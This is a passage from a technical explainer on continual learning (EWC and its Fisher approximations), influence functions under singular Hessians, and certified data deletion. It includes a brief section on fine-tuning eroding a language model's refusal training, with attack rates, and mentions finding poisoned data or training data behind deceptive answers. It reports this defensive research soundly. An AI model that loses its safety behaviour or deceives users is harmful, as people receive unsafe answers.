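Suppose the new task depends only on the first weight and has the loss ½(a − 2)². The weights (2, ½) solve both tasks with zero loss. With the full Fisher penalty, however, training ends at (2, 0), because the penalty is zero when a rises by 1 and b falls by 1. The old loss there is 0.5. Without any penalty, training ends at (2, 1), where the old output is 2 and the old loss is also 0.5. The full Fisher penalty therefore does not reduce forgetting in this example, whatever the value of ρ.

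The diagonal penalty does better. With ρ = 1, training ends at (1.5, 1), where each task has a loss of 0.125. Raising ρ to 9 gives (1.1, 1), with an old-task loss of 0.005 and a new-task loss of 0.405. Training never reaches (2, ½) because the diagonal penalty doesn't link a rise in a to a fall in b.

The full penalty fails because the valley curves while the stored matrix stays fixed. The flat direction is (1,−1) at (1,1) but (4,−1) at (2,½). de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, suspect a similar problem in a small digit classifier. They compared a penalty using the full Fisher, computed once, with their own method, which keeps re-estimating part of the curvature as the weights move. The old task's loss rose by similar amounts under both methods, but its accuracy fell less with theirs.

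### What the diagonal leaves out

Ignoring the curvature between the two toy weights hides the valley, as it did in the Laplace approximation for LoRA adapters. The diagonal approximation overstates the increase in loss from a small move along the valley and gives only half the correct increase for a move across it. In general, a diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix is zero only if changing that one weight has no first-order effect on the outputs, as with the weights of a dead unit. The diagonal does not reveal a flat direction that combines several useful weights.

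The diagonal, like a damped inverse, depends on how the network divides its output between its weights. At (2,½) its entries are ¼ and 4, so EWC would protect b sixteen times as strongly as a.

de Haan and colleagues measured the mismatch in a network small enough for them to compute the full Fisher matrix, with two hidden layers of 64 units. They treated each matrix as one long list of entries and took the cosine of the angle between the lists. The diagonal had an alignment of about 0.09 with the full matrix, against 0.01 for the identity. The square of this alignment is the diagonal's share of the sum of squared entries, so more than 99% of that sum lies off the diagonal. This is less damning than it sounds, because a matrix has far more off-diagonal entries than diagonal ones and they can add up even if each is small. When the team trained on a second pair of digits, the old task's loss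 rose most without a penalty, less with the diagonal and least with the full Fisher. So the full matrix was the better guide in this test, unlike in the toy example, perhaps because the weights didn't move as far relative to the curvature of the valley.

Results from image generators agree. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing the full empirical Fisher with its diagonal gave a relative error near 1.0, about the same as replacing it with zeros. (An alignment of 0.09 corresponds to an error of 0.996 on the same scale.) Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. When there is a lot of noise, the gradients of different examples point in nearly the same direction, so one eigenvalue dominates. The paper's method therefore stores the average gradient μ and penalises only movement along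 it, with a term proportional to (μ·(θ − θ*))².

This penalty leaves every direction but one free, and on its own it did not prevent forgetting. On digits, FID on old tasks rose by 58 points with the rank-1 penalty and 51 with the diagonal. (FID compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better.) The penalties helped when the new model was also trained to match the old one on images the old one had generated. On a sequence of 20 ImageNet tasks, forgetting was 46 points with this matching alone, 26 with matching and the diagonal penalty, and 15 with matching and the rank-1 penalty. The toy example suggests why the combination helps. A quadratic with free directions doesn't measure damage far from θ*, while the matching term evaluates the old behaviour at the current weights.

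*Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) also keeps more of the matrix by modeling interactions between weights. Its classifiers were considerably more accurate than those trained with diagonal methods, especially on long sequences of datasets.

### Why importance fades as confidence grows

The Fisher values can also shrink towards zero without any valley. In a two-class network, let z be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z is the predicted probability of the correct class minus 1. The empirical Fisher for z is the square of this derivative, so it is 10⁻⁶ when that probability is 0.999. The true Fisher averages the squared derivative over both labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities. It is about 10⁻³, because the wrong label has a probability of 0.001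 and a squared derivative close to 1.

Both numbers are correct, since the loss is almost flat at that point, but it doesn't stay flat. Moving z from 6.9 to −6.9 turns a confident right answer into a confident wrong one and raises the loss by 6.9. With ρ = 1, the quadratic penalty for this change is 0.095 using the true Fisher and 0.0001 using the empirical Fisher. EWC computes its importance values at the end of training, when the network is confident about most of its examples.

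In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) blame this effect for EWC's poor results. Their fix, EWC-DR, reverses the sign of every output score while computing the importance values. A network nearly certain of the right answer then appears nearly certain of a wrong one, so the error for the correct class is close to 1 instead of 0. They tested it on image classifiers that learn new classes in stages and never see the old images again. The table gives each method's lowest and highest final accuracy across their settings, and the largest single gain.

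| Dataset | EWC | EWC-DR | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5.5–17.8% | 18.0–50.2% | 14.6% to 50.2% |
| ImageNet-Subset | 3.7–20.8% | 17.2–66.2% | 11.4% to 66.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4.6–20.2% | 12.1–38.2% | 9.7% to 38.2% |

The largest gain came from a sequence that starts with 50 of the 100 classes and adds the rest ten at a time. A network that learned nothing after the first stage could get at most 50%, so an accuracy of 66.2% can't come from rigidity alone. In a second experiment, a model learned four tasks that combine images and text. By the end, it had lost 91% of its gain on the second task with EWC and 27% with EWC-DR, though the two methods had almost equal accuracy on each new task.

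The explanation is less well supported than the results. The reversed matrix no longer approximates the curvature of the old loss, so the Gaussian derivation doesn't apply to it. Liu and Chang also argue that the reversed matrix protects mainly the correct class's weights, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. For example, if three classes have scores of 10, 0 and −5 and the first is correct, reversal gives the third a probability of 0.993, which makes its output weights nearly as important as the correct class's.

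The baseline is also open to doubt. If every F_i shrank by the same factor, a larger ρ would completely undo the damage, so only unequal shrinking changes which weights EWC protects. Liu and Chang also built their experiments on PyCIL, a software library whose version of the Fisher is unusually crude.

### Five ways to compute the same diagonal

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) makes that criticism of PyCIL. The library adds up the gradients of a batch of examples before squaring them, so gradients that point in opposite directions cancel. At an exact minimum the gradients over the whole dataset add up to zero, so a single batch containing all the data would give every weight an importance of zero.

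van de Ven compared five versions on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks of two classes, with 30 runs of each and the best ρ for each.

| Version of the Fisher diagonal | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One label sampled per example | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Empirical, batches of 128 summed first | 83.4% | 667 s |
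| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 s |

The exact version did best, and using only 500 examples barely reduced its accuracy. But its lead over the empirical Fisher is only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference if the runs are independent, and every version beat training without a penalty by about 14 points. On split MNIST, an easier digit task, the best accuracies were nearly identical, but the batched version needed a ρ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. Copying ρ from another paper could therefore switch the protection off or make it far too strong.

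### Preserving behaviour instead of curvature

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, derives the penalty without using a posterior or assuming that θ* is a minimum. The aim is to keep the loss of each old example the same. If g is the gradient of that loss at θ*, a small move Δ changes the loss by about g·Δ. Squaring this change and averaging over the old examples gives ΔᵀMΔ, where M is the average of ggᵀ, the empirical Fisher. This is a better foundation for EWC than the Gaussian because it doesn't require an invertible matrix or assume that the empirical Fisher measures curvature. It is still a first-order approximation at θ*, so it doesn't solve the problem of the curved valley.

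The derivation also explains the fading. Each example contributes to the empirical Fisher in proportion to the square of its loss gradient, so examples the model already fits well contribute hardly anything, although later training can still ruin the model's fit to them. In the toy network at (1,1), the empirical Fisher is zero, so it provides no protection.

Mislabelled examples, by contrast, can contribute far more than their share to the empirical Fisher's diagonal. When Wiest trained small classifiers with 5% of the labels flipped, the flipped examples supplied 78% of the diagonal's sum.

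Wiest's alternative, IEWC, divides each example's contribution by s, the squared size of the loss gradient with respect to the network's outputs. For the toy network just off a perfect fit, this recovers the Gauss-Newton matrix, with rows close to (1,1) and (1,1). At an exact fit the ratio is 0/0, and the method sets it to zero. To keep the division stable, IEWC divides by s + τ instead, where τ is 1% of the median s. An example with the median s keeps 99% of its normalised weight, but one whose s is ten thousand times smaller keeps only 1%. This kind of damping therefore brings back some of the fading that the division was meant to remove.

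With ρ chosen on separate validation data, IEWC raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of objects, by 2.0 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). On TRACE, a series of language tasks, the two methods did about equally well. The same paper found that EWC-DR scored 56.9% on ImageNet-R, below EWC's 59.8%. On an image segmentation task, EWC scored 0.09, EWC-DR 0.31 and IEWC 0.47. Fading importance therefore seems to be a real problem, but its size varies a great deal between tasks, and a 2-point gain from fixing it is probably more typical than a 55-point one.

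### Does the weighting help?

Most experiments compare EWC with no penalty, which doesn't show whether the Fisher values add anything to simply keeping the weights near θ*. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on digit images with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. A penalty that treated all weights equally reduced forgetting but left the network unable to learn the new task properly. With Fisher weighting, the network learned the new task and kept the old one. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) also write in *Fishers for Free?* that Fisher weighting clearly beat an unweighted penalty, although the baseline in their tables is training with no penalty.

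Li and colleagues' main result suggests that EWC's penalty weights only need to be roughly right. The optimiser Adam keeps a running average of squared batch gradients during training. They rescaled this average, used it in place of the Fisher diagonal, and got 75.3% on a split version of CIFAR-100, against 76.0% with the Fisher and 61.8% with no penalty. The average is a poor estimate of curvature at θ* because it includes gradients from earlier parameter values and lets gradients from different examples cancel. EWC seems to depend more on a reasonable ranking of the parameters than on a Gaussian posterior.

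The room for improvement depends on the test. In the table, "task given" means that the network is given each input's task and only has to choose among that task's classes.

| Test | No penalty | EWC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100, task given | 61.8% | 76.0% | Li and colleagues |
| Split CIFAR-10, pretrained frozen layers, task given | 95.5% | 95.5% | de Haan and colleagues |
| Split Tiny-ImageNet, pretrained frozen layers, task given | 28.0% | 34.2% | de Haan and colleagues |
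| Split MNIST, task given | 98.1% | 97.2% | de Haan and colleagues |
| Split CIFAR-100, task not given | 5.9% | 5.8% | Li and colleagues |
| Split CIFAR-10, pretrained frozen layers, task not given | 19.6% | 20.9% | de Haan and colleagues |

EWC can't help much when the baseline forgets little. It fails for a different reason when the model isn't told which task an input belongs to. Training on a new class lowers the scores of all the old ones, and de Haan and colleagues point out that the size and direction of this change vary with the input. The penalty depends only on the weights, so it can't correct the change for each input. Replacing the diagonal Fisher approximation with the full Fisher matrix didn't help in their experiment, but storing 200 old examples and training on them again raised accuracy on split CIFAR-10 to 62.3%.

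### Keeping safety training during later fine-tuning

Developers have begun to use EWC to preserve safety-related behaviour. *Act on What You See* (2026) applies it to a robot navigation model that first learns to move considerately around people and then learns to slow down or stop before collisions. Squared gradients on frames without danger determine which weights EWC protects during the second stage.

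Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested the idea on LLaMA2-7B, a language model. They trained it to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on harmless data, as a customer of a fine-tuning service might. The attack rate below is the share of harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely, averaged over three test sets. DER is a replay method that stores safety examples, equal in number to 5% of the new data, together with the safe model's output scores.

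| New data | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | EWC | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | Attack rate | 66.0% | 44.8% | 0.5% |
| | Problems solved | 24.8% | 23.8% | 22.0% |
| Film reviews | Attack rate | 6.2% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| | Accuracy | 95.4% | 92.2% | 94.4% |
| Python code | Attack rate | 46.4% | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| | Problems solved | 20.7% | 8.5% | 18.9% |

EWC reduced the attack rate every time, so it preserved some of the safety training. On maths, however, the model still answered almost half the harmful prompts, and on code it lost more than half of the new skill. A different ρ might improve one of these results but worsen the other. Replay did much better on safety in all three cases with only 250 to 500 stored examples, which a company that did the safety training itself will usually still have.

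## What do influence functions measure when the Hessian has no inverse?

An influence function estimates how much one training example affects a trained network's behavior. When the Hessian has no inverse, practitioners compute a damped version, which predicts how the network would adjust if its weights and predictions had to stay close to their current values. The damped version poorly predicts the effect of deleting one example and retraining. It is better at ranking examples and at predicting the average result of retraining on random subsets of the data.

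### Where the formula needs an inverse

Let φ be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test question, and let ℓ_i be the loss on training example i. As before, adding εℓ_i to the training loss L moves the minimum at the rate −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i. By the chain rule, φ then changes at the rate

−∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ_i,

and removing one of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n. The derivation needs an invertible Hessian twice: to guarantee that there is exactly one nearby stationary point to follow, and to solve for its rate of change.

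Schioppa and colleagues prove that, from any weights with an invertible Hessian, there is a smooth path along which the gradient of the changed loss keeps its original value. The loss doesn't have to be convex, and the starting weights don't have to be a minimum. If θ* is a saddle, the formula describes how the saddle moves, although training would be unlikely to end there.

If H has a null space, the formula still has a definite answer when two conditions hold. First, ∇ℓ_i must have no component in the null space. The equation H(dθ/dε) = −∇ℓ_i then has solutions, which differ only by vectors in the null space. Second, ∇φ must have no component in the null space. All the solutions then give the same rate of change for φ, which the pseudo-inverse computes. In the toy network at (1,1), both conditions hold whenever φ and the example's loss depend on the parameters only through the output ab.

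Both conditions can fail in the earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose training examples all have x₂ = 0. The prediction at the input (0,1) is w₂, and the equations don't determine how it changes. If we add an example with input (0,1) and label 1, the equations have no solution unless w₂ is already 1. The new minimum has w₂ = 1 for every positive ε, so w₂ jumps to 1 however little weight the example gets.

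Schioppa and colleagues suggest holding the weights fixed in the null space, which is equivalent to using the Hessian's pseudo-inverse. In practice they keep only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. They prefer this to damping because the Hessian of their ResNet had an eigenvalue of about −5, while their regularisation was of order 10⁻⁴, far too small to make every eigenvalue positive.

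### The 2020 fragility results

Koh and Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017 and found that the estimates agreed well with retraining for a convolutional network with 2,600 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi tested many more networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They removed one training example at a time, continued training from the trained weights, and computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss on a test example.

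"Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" first tested Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, on a network small enough to invert its Hessian exactly. With weight decay, the correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, so the paper used a damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Replacing the exact inverse with an iterative estimate made only a small difference, so solver error was not the main problem.

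The results on larger networks are less tidy. The table gives the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
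| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On digits, weight decay helped every network, as we would expect if a singular Hessian were the problem. On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks did better without it. Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 training images, so its standard error is about 0.16 and the smaller differences could be noise. Still, a singular Hessian doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

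On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues also trained that network on all the data for two more epochs (passes through the data), as long as their retraining runs. This alone reduced the loss on one test image by 0.68. The effect they measured for removing an image therefore also included the effect of extra training, which may have been much larger than that of the removal itself.

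### Five gaps between influence and retraining

Bae and colleagues worked out where the disagreement comes from by turning full retraining into the influence estimate in five steps. Each step changes the answer by some amount:

- The warm-start gap comes from starting at the trained weights instead of the original random ones.
- The proximity gap comes from adding the damping penalty, ½γ‖θ − θ*‖².
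- The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with one that the trained weights already minimise.
- The linearisation error comes from approximating the network and the loss around the trained weights.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product only approximately.

The toy network has a warm-start gap, meaning that the result of retraining depends on whether it starts from the trained weights or the initial ones. From (½,½), gradient descent reaches (1,1), where the gradient of the single training example is zero, so the formula predicts that removing the example changes nothing. The prediction is correct if retraining starts at (1,1), because no data remain to move the weights. If retraining starts at (½,½), the weights stay there and the output is ¼ rather than 1.

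Bae and colleagues measured each gap as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
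| Autoencoder, digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The gaps can partly cancel, so their sum is only an upper limit on the total disagreement. In every neural network tested, the largest gaps come from changing which quantity is estimated, and the errors in estimating the new quantity are much smaller. This difference is least clear for the transformer, whose linearisation error is about a sixth of its proximity gap. Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rises sharply when they remove more examples at once.

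The first three changes together define the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the removal of an example with loss ℓ, it gives the weights θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ D_i(f(θ, x_i), f(θˢ, x_i)) − (1/n) ℓ(θ) + ½γ‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here f(θ, x) is the network's output and θˢ are the weights at the end of training, whether or not they have reached a minimum. The Bregman divergence D_i measures how far the loss at a new output y lies above its tangent at the old output yˢ:

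D_i(y, yˢ) = ℓ_i(y) − ℓ_i(yˢ) − ∇ℓ_i(yˢ)·(y − yˢ).

For squared error this is ½(y − yˢ)², which doesn't contain the label, so the network now trains to reproduce its own predictions. For example, if training of the toy network stops at (0.9, 0.9), its target output becomes 0.81 instead of 1.

At θˢ, the Hessian of the divergence term is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix G, so before the removal the whole objective has the Hessian G + γI, which is invertible for any positive γ. The damped Gauss-Newton formula is the first-order approximation to the PBRF.

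Bae and colleagues tested the agreement on networks trained on digits by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time, and retraining. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss under each kind of retraining.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
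| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations with ordinary retraining are even lower than those Basu and colleagues found, perhaps because they removed the examples with the highest estimated influence. Removing a random example usually has a smaller effect, which variation between training runs can hide. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this variation explains much of the poor accuracy on single examples. Using enough repeated runs, they found that common attribution methods predict the distribution of retrained networks well.

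Extra training accounts for some of the disagreement too. Bae and colleagues continued training twice, once with the example and once without, and took the difference. For a fully connected network trained on digits, this raised the rank correlation from −0.14 to 0.53, compared with 0.81 for the PBRF.

High agreement with the PBRF shows that the formula accurately solves the problem the PBRF defines, but not that γ has a sensible value, because γ appears in both. Bae and colleagues found that raising γ reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. A researcher who tuned γ for agreement with the PBRF could therefore get estimates that are further from the results of ordinary retraining.

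### Differentiating through training

Unrolled differentiation avoids the inverse by following the effect of an example through every training step. Suppose each step of gradient descent is θ ← θ − η(∇L + ε∇ℓ_i), with step size η. Let r be the derivative of the weights with respect to ε. It starts at zero, and differentiating the update gives

r ← r − ηHr − η∇ℓ_i,

with H and ∇ℓ_i taken at the current weights. The term ηHr describes how a change made early in training affects later steps. Schioppa and colleagues point out that TracIn leaves this term out and simply adds up the gradients.

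Late in training, when H and ∇ℓ_i no longer change much, we can follow r along each eigenvector of H separately. For a given eigenvector, let h and g be the curvature and the component of ∇ℓ_i in that direction.

- If h is positive and η is small enough, r settles at −g/h, the influence formula's answer.
- If h is zero and g is not, r changes by −ηg at every step and never settles.
- If both are zero, r keeps whatever value it picked up earlier in training.
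- If h is negative, r grows exponentially.

This is the intuition behind the earlier result of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, that r settles at the pseudo-inverse answer plus some vector in the null space. Their theorem covers stochastic gradient descent and makes six assumptions:

1. The Hessian of L and the gradient of ℓ_i are bounded and don't change too abruptly as the weights move.
2. The step sizes have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite one.
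3. The weights and r stay bounded throughout training.
4. At every local minimum, ∇ℓ_i has no component in the null space.
5. The non-zero eigenvalues at all the local minima stay above some fixed positive number.
6. Near the minima, training with infinitesimal steps settles quickly and uniformly.

The result also applies only to runs that end at a local minimum. At a saddle they expect r to diverge.

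Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on UCI Concrete, a dataset for predicting the strength of concrete. The correlation between the predictions of influence functions and unrolled differentiation rose to about 90% during training, and was higher with smaller steps. The gradient of φ had only a tiny component in the null space, so the undetermined part of r hardly affected the predictions. The correlation doesn't measure how well either method predicts retraining. In a separate test on the same dataset, the distribution of outputs predicted by unrolled differentiation was closer to that of retrained networks than the original distribution was.

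### Do the assumptions fit real networks?

The condition on non-zero eigenvalues holds for the toy loss, where the non-zero eigenvalue a² + b² is at least 2 on the curve ab = 1. It fails for the loss a²b², whose valleys cross at the origin. At the minimum (a, 0), the non-zero eigenvalue is 2a², which shrinks to zero as a approaches zero. The theorem therefore covers smooth valleys but not the more complicated singularities studied in singular learning theory.

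In a real network, the condition could hold with a bound too small to help. Some of the eigenvalues that Meterez and colleagues measured were about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. If the step size is the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue, r would reach only about 6% of its limit in a direction that flat after 100,000 steps of gradient descent, whereas influence functions without damping would use the full limit.

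The condition on ∇ℓ_i is easier to defend. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that it holds for every flat direction that comes from a symmetry of the network, such as the rescaling of a ReLU unit, because moving along such a direction changes no example's loss. With squared error and G in place of H, the condition holds for every training example, because G includes the output derivatives that make up the example's gradient. It is more likely to fail for new data. The gradient of the added example with input (0,1) was entirely in the null space, and a document about a topic missing from the training data might behave similarly.

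Experiments cast the most doubt on the assumption that r stays bounded. Schioppa and colleagues found that, with a constant learning rate, r grew faster than linearly with the number of steps. Negative curvature could explain this. Their ResNet had an eigenvalue of −5. With a step size of 0.01, r would grow along that eigenvector by 5% per step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps. A network with such an eigenvalue has not reached a minimum, so its behaviour doesn't contradict the theorem, but the theorem is of little use for predicting it. The proof applies better to small networks trained for a long time with shrinking steps than to large language models.

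### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, change the quantity they differentiate. Instead of φ at one minimum, they take the average of φ over a distribution of weights with density proportional to exp(−Σ c_jℓ_j(θ)) times a prior, where c_j is the weight on example j. The derivative of this average with respect to c_i is

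−Cov(ℓ_i, φ).

Raising c_i makes weights with a high loss on example i less likely. If φ also tends to be high at those weights, its average falls. The covariance between φ and the loss on example i exists even when the Hessian is singular, provided the distribution is well behaved.

The toy network can be checked by hand. With n observations of the label 1, and a restricted to values between ½ and 2, the output ab is exactly Gaussian, with mean 1 and variance 1/n. An extra example with label 2 has loss ½(ab − 2)², and the covariance of this loss with ab is −1/n, so adding the example raises the average output at a rate of 1/n. This agrees with the pseudo-inverse, which gave a rate of 1 per unit of ε. The covariance calculation needs no inverse or damping, even though the samples spread along a curved valley.

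A large network's full posterior is too hard to sample, so Kreer and colleagues sample near the checkpoint θ*, with the same kind of sampler that estimates the learning coefficient. As before, nβ scales the loss and κ sets the strength of the pull back towards θ*. The procedure is:

1. Start a chain at θ* and record the loss on every training example and test example of interest.
2. Take one step of the sampler.
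3. Record the losses again and repeat, usually for a few hundred steps and several chains.
4. Compute the covariance between the recorded losses of each training example and each test example.

The pull towards θ* reintroduces damping. Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of the covariance is the damped influence formula, with damping γ = κ/(nβ) when the formula is written for the average loss. In their main retraining test, κ was 10,000 and nβ was 200, so γ was 50. Their other settings give values from 3.5 to 100, whereas common defaults for influence functions are 0.01 or less.

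With γ = 50, the leading term is close to a dot product of gradients, except in directions with curvature of order 50 or more. Yet the covariance method predicted retraining better than dot products did in that test. The steepest directions or the higher-order terms may account for the difference. The paper notes that the higher-order terms might explain some of its results but doesn't rule out simpler causes such as approximation error.

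The team ran the test five times on a ResNet-9 with 2 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, using 100 retrained networks. They scored each method with a version of the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The covariance method did slightly better than EK-FAC when attributing to small sets of training images and slightly worse on large sets, where the difference was within the margin of error. Both beat TRAK and dot products. However, the scores varied substantially between repeats, and EK-FAC was about five times faster.

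Kreer and colleagues got worse results with the covariance method on Pythia-14M, a small language model they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The method scored 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for dot products, even after a wide search for good sampling settings. They attribute the low score to the difficulty of choosing those settings, which also define the distribution the method samples from.

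The covariance method's main advantage is that it takes less time and disk space on large models. EK-FAC must first fit its approximation of the curvature, which took up 41 GiB of disk space for a model with 2.8 billion weights, but it can then reuse the fit for any number of test examples. The covariance method has nothing to fit, but it runs every example through the network at every step. For 400 training sequences and 18 test prompts, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models. The team didn't retrain models of that size, so the accuracy of the covariance method's results on them is unknown.

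### Does a more accurate inverse help?

A more accurate inverse usually improves predictions of retraining. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues compared their solver ASTRA with EK-FAC in seven settings, from small regression networks to GPT-2. In each setting, they retrained on 100 random halves of the training data, usually with several random seeds, which for GPT-2 meant fine-tuning 1,000 models. ASTRA had the higher LDS in almost every setting. It also improved SOURCE, an approximation to unrolled differentiation that divides training into segments and treats the curvature as constant within each.

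These gains seem to conflict with the tiny solver errors that Bae and colleagues reported, but they ran LiSSA for 5,000 to 10,000 iterations and averaged five repeats, while EK-FAC has a built-in error because it ignores curvature between layers. They also measured distances between outputs on the training data, which low-curvature directions hardly affect.

Directions with small eigenvalues matter for attribution. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that keeping only the directions with eigenvalues above a threshold lowered the score, and that higher thresholds lowered it more. This is evidence against keeping only the largest eigenvalues, which Schioppa and colleagues proposed as a remedy for a singular Hessian.

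Even an exact inverse would leave the warm-start gap, since each training run can end in a different part of the valley or in another valley. Averaging the estimates from several trained networks reduces this gap. On clothing images, ASTRA's advantage over EK-FAC became much larger after averaging, which suggests that differences between runs had hidden the benefit of a better inverse. ASTRA's scores of around 0.5 to 0.6 mean that influence functions can predict some of the effect of changing half the data, although their derivation covers only infinitesimal changes.

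### Ranking examples and predicting retraining

Some safety work, such as looking for mislabelled or poisoned data or for the documents behind a worrying answer, needs only a ranking. If the important examples are near the top, someone can then read them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that researchers have used influence functions this way to study how a 52-billion-parameter language model generalises. Kreer and colleagues' method can rank individual tokens, and in Pythia-2.8B it linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

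Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of digit images, then ranked all the images by self-influence, the estimated effect of removing an image on the loss for that same image. With scores from the PBRF, checking the top 20% of images found over 80% of the mislabelled ones. Influence functions also did better than checking at random. These results are only limited evidence that the inverse Hessian helps, because random checking was the only baseline. Mislabelled images often have large gradients, so ranking by gradient size alone might have worked nearly as well.

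Correcting a particular mistake requires more than ranking training examples by influence, but it doesn't require predicting the result of full retraining. Schioppa and colleagues corrected wrong predictions in language and vision models by taking a few gradient steps on influential examples. The first-order formula suits this use because so few steps don't move the weights far.

Other uses depend on what a new training run would produce. A developer who filters out documents about dangerous pathogens wants to know what a model trained without them could still do. An investigator who says that a model would not have deceived its users without certain training data is also making a claim about a different training run. Bae and colleagues' estimates for single examples had almost no correlation with the results of retraining from scratch. For large subsets, a score of 0.5 or 0.6 is good enough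 to help a developer choose which filters to try, but not to replace training and testing the filtered model. Deletion certificates are stricter because they require a guaranteed limit on how far the edited model can be from a retrained one.

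## What does a deletion certificate prove for a deep network?

A deletion certificate is a mathematical guarantee that limits how easily anyone could distinguish a model after chosen training examples have been removed from one retrained without them. For convex models such as logistic regression, a Newton step (a jump to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation of the loss) and a little noise can give a strong certificate. For deep networks with flat directions, the main published bound on the error of this step is no better than the bound for leaving the weights unchanged. Certificates that don't use the Hessian do hold for deep networks, but they either require enough noise to erase most of what the network learned or assume that retraining would produce nearby weights.

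### What the certificate compares

An unlearning procedure takes the trained weights and a forget set, and outputs new weights with some random noise. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call it (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible weights,

P(unlearned weights in S) ≤ e^ε P(retrained weights in S) + δ,

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The definition adapts differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Later papers usually add the same noise to the retrained weights before comparing.

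If ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, an attacker whose test wrongly flags 1% of retrained networks can correctly flag at most 2.7% of unlearned ones. At ε = 100, the factor e^ε is about 10⁴³, which is too large to limit the attacker in practice. At δ = 1, the inequality holds for any two models.

A deletion certificate covers the removal of specific training examples, but not of the facts they contain. If the same facts appear in the retain set, a network retrained without the forget set would still learn them. A certificate also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a procedure that replaces every weight with noise would qualify for one.

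Without added noise, a model's weights can be close to the retrained weights and still reveal that a deleted example was used in training. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one feature appears in only one training example. Training without that example leaves the feature's weight at exactly zero, so even a tiny nonzero weight after deletion shows that the example was used.

### Why the recipe works for convex models

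The usual recipe has two parts. The first is a Newton step on the retain set's loss L_r,

θ̃ = θ* − H⁻¹∇L_r(θ*),

which is the influence formula with the Hessian taken on the retain set. The second adds Gaussian noise to each weight with standard deviation

σ = (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ)),

where Δ is now a proven limit on the distance from θ̃ to the retrained weights. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 4.8Δ.

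The certificate is therefore only as reliable as Δ. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* that the error of the Newton step is at most ½M‖H⁻¹‖D², where D is the distance between the original and retrained weights and M bounds how fast the Hessian changes with the weights.

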